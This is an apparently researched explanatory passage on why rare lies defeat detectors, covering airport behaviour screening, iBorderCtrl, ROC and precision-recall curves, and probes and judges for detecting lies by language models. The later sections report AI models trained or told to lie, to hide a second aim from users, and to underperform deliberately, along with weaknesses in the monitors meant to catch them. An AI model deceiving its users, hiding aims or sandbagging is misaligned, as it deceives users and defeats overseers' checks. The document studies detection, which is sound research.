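About one referral in 140 ended in an arrest. The common reasons were immigration offences, outstanding warrants, false documents and drugs, and GAO identified no terrorist among those arrested. Arrests are also a poor measure of who lied, since police may arrest someone on an old warrant who told the truth at the airport, or release someone who lied.

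GAO found that at least 16 people later accused of involvement in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions in total. It could not establish whether behaviour-detection officers had been on duty each time. Even if they had been, they flagged so few passengers that we should expect them to miss nearly every terrorist. Referring one passenger in 13,000 implies a threshold about 3.8 standard deviations above the average innocent passenger. At that threshold, an officer with an A of 0.90 would refer about 2.4% of terrorists, and would miss on all 23 occasions more often than not. An officer no better than Bond and DePaulo's judges would refer about one terrorist in 5,000. These figures are rough estimates because they come from the extreme tail of the bell curve. Officers also watched only some of the passengers, so their real threshold was lower, but they could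 not refer a terrorist they did not watch.

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published a validation study of SPOT in 2011. The study compared passengers referred by officers with passengers chosen at random, and counted how many in each group were high-risk, meaning they had false documents or prohibited items or were arrested. According to TSA's summary, SPOT was nine times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger.

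A ratio of nine is respectable, and it happens to equal the factor by which a flag from the 90% detector raises the odds of a lie. But 23 journeys in 2 billion is about one in 87 million. If a referral also made a passenger nine times as likely to be a terrorist, which the study could not test, the chance would rise to about one in 10 million.

In 2013 GAO concluded that the study had not shown the indicators to be effective. Some of the data were unreliable, and officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so they may have searched the others harder. GAO also found that referral rates differed widely between airports, and 21 of the 25 officers it interviewed considered some of the indicators subjective. GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on the programme, which had cost about $900 million since 2007, until there was scientific evidence for it.

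Homeland Security rejected the recommendation and stood by its study. It objected that GAO had relied on laboratory research about detecting lies, while the officers' job was to notice high-risk behaviour of any kind. The objection has some merit, because filming a student describing his opinions is very different from watching a nervous smuggler in a queue. But if the laboratory research doesn't apply, the programme has less outside evidence to support it. TSA later cut the list to 36 indicators, and in 2017 GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

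### iBorderCtrl

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with trials planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before a journey, a traveller would answer an animated border guard's questions through a webcam, and software would look for signs of deception in small facial movements. The developers tested the lie detector on 32 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie, and reported an accuracy of about 75%, which they hoped to raise to 85%.

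With 32 people, the margin of error on 75% is about 15 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The volunteers also had little to lose, and those who lied had been asked to do so.

Suppose the 75% accuracy holds for both lies and truths, and that 100 of 100,000 travellers lie to the animated guard. The software would flag 75 of the liars and about 25,000 honest travellers, or 333 for each liar caught. At 85% accuracy, it would still flag about 15,000 honest travellers, or 176 for each liar caught. A busy crossing could hardly question so many people closely, and guards who found nothing in hundreds of cases in a row would presumably start ignoring the flags.

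These figures are calculated as if each traveller gave only one answer. If the software judges each answer separately and wrongly rejects a quarter of the true ones, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions will, on average, have four answers marked as false. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border, and it marked four of her 16 honest answers as false. Her result is consistent with the developers' own figure, though one traveller's result can't confirm an error rate.

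The project replied that a human guard would make the decision, using the lie detector's score together with checks of documents, fingerprints and other records. The European Commission added that iBorderCtrl was research and that it had no plan to install the system at borders. Combining the score with better evidence would certainly reduce the number of people wrongly stopped, but most of the improvement would come from the other evidence, because a flag that triples the odds of lying raises a one in 1,000 chance only to about one in 330.

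## ROC curves and precision-recall curves when lies are rare

Even a far better detector than iBorderCtrl can produce mostly false flags. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would score a random lie above a random truth 98 times in 100. Researchers report AUROCs in this range for some lie detectors for language models. If the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, the detector's d′ is about 2.90.

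The table uses the same model as the spy example to show how this detector would perform at four thresholds on a million statements that include 1,000 lies. The last column gives the share of flags that would be correct if half the statements were lies.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Correct flags, 1 in 1,000 lying | Correct flags, half lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
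| 10% | 95% | 948 | 99,900 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 72% | 718 | 9,990 | 7% | 98.6% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 426 | 999 | 30% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 21% | 208 | 100 | 68% | 99.95% |

The strictest threshold may suit a researcher who wants a few hundred suspicious statements to read, but it misses 792 of the 1,000 lies, so it is no use to a security officer who has to catch most liars.

A researcher who tested this detector on equal numbers of lies and truths would see no problem, because at least 90% of the flags would be correct at every threshold in the table. The AUROC would be 0.98 whether lies were rare or as common as truths.

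### Deriving one curve from the other

A precision-recall curve plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (the sensitivity) as the threshold moves. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate it from the ROC curve. Precision is 1 ÷ (1 + false positive index), which, for a base rate p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, works out as

precision = (p × s) ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

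For a detector that guesses, s equals f at every threshold, and the formula reduces to precision = p. The chance level of a precision-recall curve is therefore the base rate, whereas a guessing detector has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate. The formula also works backwards:

f = s × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for any fixed set of test cases, a detector's ROC curve and precision-recall curve determine each other, except where the detector catches no lies. They also proved that if one detector is at least as good as another all along the ROC curve, it is at least as good all along the precision-recall curve, and vice versa. This is because, at the same sensitivity, the detector with fewer false positives has the higher precision.

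If half of all statements are lies, the example detector's precision stays close to 100% until it has caught nearly all the lies, and the area under its precision-recall curve is about 0.98. If only one statement in 1,000 is a lie, precision falls to 68% when the detector has caught a fifth of the lies and to 7% when it has caught 72%, and the area is about 0.34. The area is lower because lies are rare, but it is still about 340 times the chance level of 0.001, so the detector's output still provides a great deal of information about which statements are lies.

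Researchers who have results for only a few thresholds can join the points with straight lines on an ROC curve, as the National Research Council did in its analysis of polygraph studies. A user can reach any point on such a line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends. On a precision-recall curve, however, a straight line exaggerates performance. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives (the cases a detector is looking for) and 2,000 negatives. One threshold flags five positives and five negatives, and a lower one flags ten positives and 30 negatives, so precision falls from 50% to 25%. A threshold between them that caught seven positives would flag about 15 negatives, for a precision of 32%, but a straight line gives 40%.

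The error can be much larger. In another of their examples, the only measured threshold catches 2% of the positives and produces no false positives. Joining that point to the ends of the graph with straight lines gives an area of 0.50, while the correct method gives 0.031.

### Equal areas, different detectors

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and perform very differently at low false positive rates. The simplest way to construct such a pair is to keep the bell curves but let their widths differ. The general formulas, which *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* uses for medical tests, are

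sensitivity = Φ(a + b × z(false positive rate)) and AUROC = Φ(a ÷ √(1 + b²))

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance in standard deviations back into a percentage. The gap between the average scores for lies and truths, divided by the standard deviation of lies, is a. The standard deviation of truths divided by that of lies is b. If the two standard deviations are equal, b is 1 and a is d′.

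All three detectors in this table have an AUROC of 0.98. The last column again assumes one lie in 1,000.

| Scores | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | Sensitivity at 0.01% | Correct flags at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies spread 1.5 times as widely as truths | 82% | 50% | 83% |
| Equal spread | 72% | 21% | 68% |
| Truths spread 1.5 times as widely as lies | 58% | 3% | 23% |

At the strict threshold, one detector catches about 16 times as many lies as another with the same AUROC. The worst detector is the one whose scores for honest statements vary most, because a few of those scores are extremely high and the threshold has to be above nearly all of them. A lie detector that reacts to nervousness could easily have this problem.

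The two accounts of human judges, with and without transparent liars, are another such pair, because both give an AUROC of about 0.57.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers, each with an AUROC of 0.8. One ranked many of its positives near the top, while the other separated positives from negatives mainly lower down the ranking. The score distributions they chose imply that at a false positive rate of 1%, the first classifier catches 32% of the positives and the second catches 4%.

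Researchers have found such differences in real systems too. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attempts to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One simple method guesses that it was if the model makes a small error on it. On an image classifier, with half the records from the training data, this method was right 60% of the time, so it looked moderately successful. But it did no better than chance at false positive rates below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified none of the training records. Its successes came from recognising records that were not in the training data, which is useless to someone who wants to accuse a company of using a particular file.

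### Measures for low false positive rates

The AUROC averages sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Carlini and colleagues object that this includes rates above 50%, where no practical attack would operate. They recommend reporting sensitivity at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

How low the false positive rate should be depends partly on the base rate. With one lie in 1,000, the example detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.03% for half of its flags to be right, and it then catches 30% of lies. Its sensitivity is much higher at a false positive rate of 1%, but 93% of its flags are wrong at that rate.

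Sensitivity at a single threshold can be unstable, or the threshold can be chosen because it gives a good result, so some researchers prefer the partial area, which is the area under the ROC curve up to some maximum false positive rate. Dividing it by that maximum gives the average sensitivity over the range. For false positive rates up to 1%, the three detectors with AUROCs of 0.98 have average sensitivities of 75%, 59% and 40%, in the order of the table. *LeakBoost* (2026), another study of attacks on training data, uses sensitivity at low false positive rates and partial area as its main measures and reports the full area only as a supplement.

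A study's conclusion can depend on whether it compares results at a single false positive rate or over a range of rates. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a study that compared CT scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. The difference was statistically significant at a false positive rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0% to 10%.

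The maximum false positive rate also has to suit the problem. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, set it at 10%, following the custom in their field of immunology. That is far too high for lies as rare as one in 1,000, because nine-tenths of the range from 0 to 10% lies above 1%, where nearly every flag from the example detector is false.

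Plotting the ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis removes the need to choose a maximum false positive rate. On an ordinary ROC graph, false positive rates below 1% occupy one hundredth of the width, so the three detectors would be hard to tell apart there. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, the same rates occupy three-fifths of the width. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full curve in this form as well as any single figure. However, a logarithmic axis can't include zero. Richardson and colleagues point out that on some of these graphs the number of negatives in the test determines where the axis starts, so areas from tests of different sizes can't be compared.

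### How many honest examples a low rate requires

These measures are not very useful if the test has too few honest statements. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n independent honest statements. If its true false positive rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about e^(−nf) when f is small. That probability falls to 5% when nf is about 3. Any true rate above about 3/n would give this result less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence limit on f is about 3/n.

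*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no deaths, for samples of more than 30. The rule also explains the 2.6% for the polygraph study with no errors among 115 people (3 ÷ 115). To show that a detector's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs to test it on about 30,000 honest statements and get no false alarms.

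A smaller test reveals little about how often a flag is right. If a detector catches 21% of lies and raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest statements, the upper limit on its false positive rate is 0.3%. When one statement in 1,000 is a lie, the share of flags that are right could be anywhere from about 6% to 100%. With no false alarms on 30,000 honest statements, the lower figure rises to about 68%.

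Even 30,000 honest statements may not be enough in practice. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would raise three false alarms on average in such a test and would have only a 5% chance of raising none. A detector with a tenth of that rate would still raise at least one about a quarter of the time. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) make the same point about medicine, where if none of n patients suffers a side effect, three of the next n may well do so. They also extend the rule to cases where some events have occurred. On the usual calculation, the upper limit is about 4.7/n after one false alarm and 6.3/n after two, so the researcher would need roughly 47,000 honest statements in the first case and 63,000 in the second.

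The rule assumes that the statements are independent. Thirty thousand answers from 30 people, or from a language model given 30 prompts, could contain far less information than 30,000 independent ones, because a person or prompt that causes one false alarm may cause hundreds. Choosing the best of several detectors can also make the 3/n limit too low. If a developer tries 20 unrelated detectors on the same statements, and each has a true false-alarm rate of exactly 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one raises no false alarms. The developer would need to test the chosen detector on new honest statements.

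A test set needs far fewer lies than truths, even if lies are common in the population. With 100 lies, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 21% is about eight percentage points either way, which is tolerable.

### The case for precision-recall curves

Machine-learning researchers disagree about which curve to use when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich argued that an ROC curve can then make an algorithm look too good, because with so many negatives, a large increase in false positives hardly changes the false positive rate. The same increase sharply lowers precision, which compares false positives with true positives. Davis and Goadrich also constructed two curves, again for 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One had the higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.813) but a precision-recall area of only 0.038, compared with 0.514 for the other, which had placed over half of its positives near the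 top.

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the case more strongly. In their simulation, the classifier that separated positives from negatives mainly in the lower part of its ranking caught half of the positives at a false positive rate of 16%. Its ROC curve was the same whatever the ratio of positives to negatives, but its precision at that point fell from about 75% with equal numbers of each to about 25% with ten negatives for each positive.

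They also reassessed programs that look for the genes of microRNAs (small molecules that help regulate genes) on 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real genes. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of 0.054. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. Someone who compared only the AUROCs would have thought the first program was clearly better.

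### The objections

Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve and the base rate together are enough to calculate precision, because the curve's coordinates are the sensitivity and the false positive rate. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same apart from random variation, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the chance level from that area, or dividing the area by it, didn't remove the effect of the base rate, so precision-recall areas from tests with different base rates are not comparable.

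Their results depend on adding negatives of the same kind. When they added only very easy negatives to a real dataset about antibodies, the AUROC rose and the precision-recall area did not change. This effect could seriously mislead researchers testing lie detectors. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on difficult truths, such as embarrassing admissions. If a researcher adds nine innocuous remarks for each difficult truth, and every lie scores higher than all of these remarks, the AUROC becomes (0.1 × 0.80) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.98. The detector is no better and raises exactly as many false alarms. The higher figure is accurate only for a population with the same mixture of easy and difficult truths.

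McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, focus on the areas and accept that the curves themselves can be informative. ("AUPRC" is the area under the precision-recall curve.) They start by taking each lie's score in turn as the threshold. The AUROC is then 1 minus the average false positive rate at those thresholds. The precision-recall area has a similar form, but it divides each false positive rate by the flag rate at the same threshold:

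precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false positive rate ÷ flag rate)

The fewest statements are flagged at the highest thresholds, so false positives with very high scores reduce the precision-recall area the most. Suppose ten of 10,000 statements are lies, and the highest-scoring lie ranks second, behind a truthful statement. Swapping those two raises the AUROC by 0.00001 and the precision-recall area by 0.05. Moving the lowest-scoring lie from 1,001st place to 1,000th raises the AUROC by the same amount, but raises the precision-recall area by only about 0.000001.

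McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how people will use the scores, not on rarity alone. They recommend the precision-recall area when only the top-scoring cases will get an expensive follow-up, as with candidate drugs. They recommend the AUROC for comparisons with no particular use in mind. They also recommend it when a miss would be very harmful, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and the order of the highest scores won't affect which patients the test misses.

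They also object that choosing a model by its precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, improving the precision-recall area mainly helped the first group, and in the more realistic version it lowered the second group's AUROC. On real datasets, the results were mixed when the two groups had similar rates, and the bias grew as the rates diverged. If job applicants lie more often than long-serving employees, an agency that chose a lie detector this way might get one that works well on applicants and badly on employees.

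McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves but didn't say that the area under them is a better measure. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, still repeats the claim and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about software that looks for early signs of cancer in the esophagus, is more cautious and says that neither area reflects the workload that false alarms create.

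### Which curve to use for which question

Specifying the question resolves most of the disagreement over which curve to use. The ROC curve shows how well a detector separates lies from truths regardless of how common lies are, while the precision-recall curve shows what fraction of flags will be correct at a particular population's base rate.

For screening, the area under either curve is a poor substitute for the curve itself. The AUROC mostly reflects thresholds that nobody would use when lies are rare, and the precision-recall area depends on a base rate that the screener usually doesn't know. McDermott and colleagues' argument about harmful misses doesn't justify using the AUROC, because a screener who must catch 95% of lies can look up the false positive rate at that sensitivity, which is about 10% for the example detector.

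Carlini and colleagues prefer ROC curves partly because the base rate is often unknown, as it is for lies. A precision-recall curve from a laboratory test with equal numbers of lies and truths can also mislead, since the example detector would score 0.98 on that too. A better method is to choose a point on the ROC curve with a low false positive rate and calculate the precision for several plausible base rates. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, 95% of the example detector's flags would be right if one statement in 100 were a lie, 68% if one in 1,000 were, and 17% if one in 10,000 were.

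## Laboratory tests of lie detectors for language models

Polygraph researchers struggled to find enough people whose guilt they could confirm, and their median dataset of 48 people was too small to measure a false positive rate of 1%. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models can run tests large enough to measure that rate. They can put thousands of questions to the same model, tell it to lie on half of them, and record the numbers it computes while it answers. They still have to choose a threshold that works on new text and find out what the model believed when it answered.

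### How the detectors read a model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its many layers. A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

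Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one layer. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples labelled honest or deceptive, without changing the language model.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

- The Apollo probe copies the linear probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It learns from true and false facts that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive. To score a new message, it averages the scores of all the tokens in the message.
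- The did-you-lie probe asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at its yes or no. The model can deny everything, because the probe looks for signs that the denial is false.
- The unrelated-questions classifier comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) and needs no activations. It puts 50 yes/no questions to the model after the suspect statement, all on other subjects, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
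- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation, including the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer, but not the instruction that told the model to lie. It rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.

For the first three detectors, Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. They chose the judge's threshold of 8 by rule of thumb, without fixing its false positive rate in advance.

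### How researchers make the lies

Cooney and colleagues built their main test set by having each model answer every trivia question twice, once with an instruction that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly when given neither instruction, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. This produced about 5,000 answers, using 64 instructions of each kind.

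Another collection, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), has a section built in a similar way. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which used this section to train probes, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The last condition excludes honest mistakes.

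It is sensible to test a detector on equal numbers of lies and truths when measuring its sensitivity. If only one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a set of 5,000 would contain five lies, too few to measure sensitivity reliably. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of truths passed. This measure doesn't depend on the ratio of lies to truths in the test, and a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

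### The threshold behind the 96%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. When they corrected the mistake, sensitivity on a set of role-played deceptions fell from 96% to 73.2%.

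The mistake was in how the code set the threshold. The probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores, so for a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the honest responses' averages. Instead, the code pooled the tokens from all the honest responses and used the 99th percentile of their individual scores as the threshold for whole responses.

The correction lowered the sensitivity, which means that the pooled threshold was too lenient. We might have expected it to be too strict, because averages usually vary less than the values that go into them. Differences in response length could explain why it was too lenient. Suppose that 970 honest responses have 200 tokens each, another 30 have only ten, and every token in the short responses has a high score. The short responses are 3% of the total but contain only 0.15% of the tokens. A threshold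 that 1% of tokens exceed could then be below the scores of all 30 short responses, and the probe would flag 3% of honest responses instead of 1%.

The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of how much the error could matter. A detector that catches 73.2% of lies at a false positive rate of 1% has a d′ of about 2.94, nearly the same as the example detector with an AUROC of 0.98. Catching 96% of lies would raise its false positive rate to about 12%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the sensitivity.

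### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

All four detectors did reasonably well on lies that a prompt induced. Cooney and colleagues tested them on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the did-you-lie probe and 0.81 for the unrelated-questions classifier. The judge scored 0.95 or more on about half the models. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

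The judge scored 0.52 to 0.60, close to guessing, on four older models that don't write out their reasoning. The other detectors scored 0.70 to 0.84 on the same models, so much of the judge's success elsewhere must come from reading the reasoning.

Developers who worry about deception are mostly concerned with lies that nobody asked for. Researchers imitate these by training a model to lie and then removing the instruction. Kretschmar and colleagues included such models in Liars' Bench and found that probes and the unrelated-questions method were often close to chance on the collection. Those results are hard to interpret, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex. In the last two cases, a good lie detector should not flag the statement.

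Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own, all based on two closely related Qwen models. Some assume the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To test whether these models held that belief, the researchers asked them for French translations, in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and set other tasks in which gender mattered but wasn't mentioned. The models based on the newer Qwen acted on the assumption 78% of the time, compared with 49% for the Liars' Bench model that assumes the user is a man.

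On these 13 models, three of the detectors did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's median balanced accuracy was 0.82.

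The Apollo probe's scores carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.75, even though its balanced accuracy of 0.52 was close to chance. On the bell-curve model, a detector with that AUROC catches about 9% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The probe's low balanced accuracy is therefore about what we should expect from a weak detector with a strict threshold.

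The did-you-lie probe has the same AUROC but a higher balanced accuracy, which could have happened in at least two ways. Its threshold may have shifted, so that it flagged about 43% of lies and 13% of truths. Or it may have kept its false positive rate of 1% and caught 31% of lies, because some lies were unusually easy to detect. Both cases give the same balanced accuracy, but with one lie in 1,000, about 0.3% of the probe's flags would be correct in the first case and 3% in the second.

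### Lies confirmed by the model's own reasoning

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's strong performance, 0.82, is partly a result of how they selected conversations, a problem polygraph researchers would recognise. They removed any conversation in which the model's written reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning.

This effect resembles confession bias in polygraph field studies. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. The judge catches 80% of those 60 and none of the other 40. A researcher who keeps only the lies revealed in the reasoning measures a sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure is 48%. Nobody knows how many lies the selection left out in the actual data, so nobody can correct for it.

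Asking the model directly avoids this selection, but it can produce many false positives. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model that many earlier studies used, about four kinds of hidden behaviour that it had never been trained to show. It confessed in 31 of 160 answers, a false positive rate of 19%. One Qwen model confessed in one of 160 answers and the other in four. A follow-up question can therefore be far more useful with one model than with another.

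### FIBS, a much larger training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Telling FIBS* that earlier probes had learned from too few kinds of lie. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and trained both linear and larger probes on them. Exactly half of the conversations contain a falsehood. Some of the larger probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

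About three-quarters of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. Both the earlier answer and the reply may be true or false. If the assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits it, the conversation counts as honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the wrong answer.

The best probe for one large Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.998 on conversations held back from this collection. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested probes on two separate benchmarks of agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. Some of the agents had a second aim that they were told to hide from the user. After each step, the researchers added a question about hidden aims, wrote in the answers "yes" and "no" themselves, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two benchmarks,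 compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions as text.

The sensitivities at a false positive rate of 1% varied far more. On the first benchmark, the best probe caught 73.0% of the relevant steps by the largest Qwen model, 64.5% by Kimi K3 and 45.6% by Nemotron-3 Ultra. The best kind of probe also differed between models. A linear probe was best on Nemotron but caught only 16.4% of the relevant steps by Kimi K3, so an operator couldn't assume that the best probe for one model would work well on another.

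Hollinsworth and colleagues also retested the seven kinds of lying model that Cooney and colleagues had trained, and added one of their own. Their probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide an assumption about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at maths. Most of these are much higher than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues found.

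The larger training set may not be the only reason the main probe scored well. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a method without a probe, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the main probe. They also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not, which probably removed some of the hardest cases of both kinds.

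### The results with one lie in 1,000

The table uses the main results to show what proportion of flags would be correct at two base rates. The figures for the chain-of-thought judge are based on the assumption that a balanced accuracy of 0.82 means it classifies 82% of lies and 82% of truths correctly. For the agents, each step counts as a separate case.

| Detector and test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct flags, half lying | Correct flags, 1 in 1,000 lying |
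|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, as published | 96% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| The same probe, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 99% | 7% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Qwen agent | 73.0% | 1% | 99% | 7% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Nemotron agent | 45.6% | 1% | 98% | 4% |
| Cooney and colleagues, judge on models trained to lie | 82% | 18% | 82% | 0.5% |

The correction to the 2025 probe reduced its sensitivity by nearly a quarter. But if one case in 1,000 is a lie, the share of flags that are correct falls only from 9% to 7%, because the false positive rate is still 1%.

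The judge's figure of 0.5% correct flags matches the National Research Council's result for the polygraph at its suspicious threshold, where about one in 200 people who failed was a spy. The judge's figure depends heavily on the assumption that its error rate is the same for lies and truths. A judge that caught 65% of lies and flagged 1% of truths would have the same balanced accuracy of 0.82, but 6% of its flags would be right.

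A language model that acts as a monitor can also have a minimum false positive rate that no threshold can lower. In the agent tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate about 5% of the honest steps or was blocked by its provider from doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted these cases as the highest level of suspicion because an operator would have to investigate them. If one step in 1,000 were a lie, only about 2% of such a monitor's flags would be correct, even if it caught every lie.

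### Whether a threshold works on new text

A false positive rate of 1% in a test is useful only if the same threshold gives about 1% elsewhere. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper about detecting attempts to get round a model's safety training, measures this separately. The researcher sets the threshold on one collection of harmless text, then uses the same threshold on a second harmless collection and measures the share that the detector flags. The AUROC can't reveal a shift in the false positive rate between collections, because it depends only on how the detector ranks cases.

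If all the corrected probe's scores, for lies and truths alike, were half a standard deviation higher in real use than in the test, its sensitivity would rise from 73% to 87%, but its false positive rate would also rise, from 1% to 3.4%. With one lie in 1,000, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 7% to 2.5%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for their agent tests on the test data. For each detector, they used the 99th percentile of the scores for honest steps, which fixed the false positive rate at 1%. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it provides no evidence that the rate would stay at 1% on other tasks. The Qwen figure also comes from 16,896 honest steps in only 14 scenarios, so the steps are far from independent.

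Thresholds set on ordinary requests, like those of Cooney and colleagues, are at least tested on new text. But false positives may be far less likely on requests for recipes and summaries than on the conversations a screener cares about, such as an honest denial under questioning. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives "may be a challenge for realistic deployments". On their second benchmark, they had to use a more specific question to limit false positives, which is harder to do with longer transcripts.

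### Mistakes in the labels

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training collection are wrong, with a range of 0.57% to 0.99%. That rate is low and should do little harm in a collection that is half lies, but it would ruin a test on real traffic, where lies are rare.

Suppose a researcher collects 100,000 real statements, 100 of them lies, and mislabels 0.74% of both the lies and the truths. The researcher then labels about 739 honest statements as lies, along with 99 of the actual lies. A perfect detector flags only the actual lies, so it seems to catch just 99 of the 838 statements labelled as lies, or 12%. When the error rate in the labels is higher than the base rate of lying, most of the statements labelled as lies are honest.

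A balanced test has a milder form of the problem. If 0.74% of the examples labelled honest are really lies, a perfect detector has a measured false positive rate of 0.74%. Anyone who applied that rate to a population with one lie in 1,000 would conclude that only 12% of the detector's flags were correct, even though all of them were.

Rechecking by hand every supposedly honest example that the detector flags is an obvious remedy and takes little work, but it biases the result unless the researcher also rechecks examples that the detector passed. The study of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage had a similar flaw, because examiners had a reason to look for problems with only some of the results.

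The 0.74% figure may also be too low. Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models to filter their labels, then measured the remaining errors by comparing the labels with the judgments of another model, Claude Fable 5. If the models misjudged the same conversations, the comparison would miss those errors.

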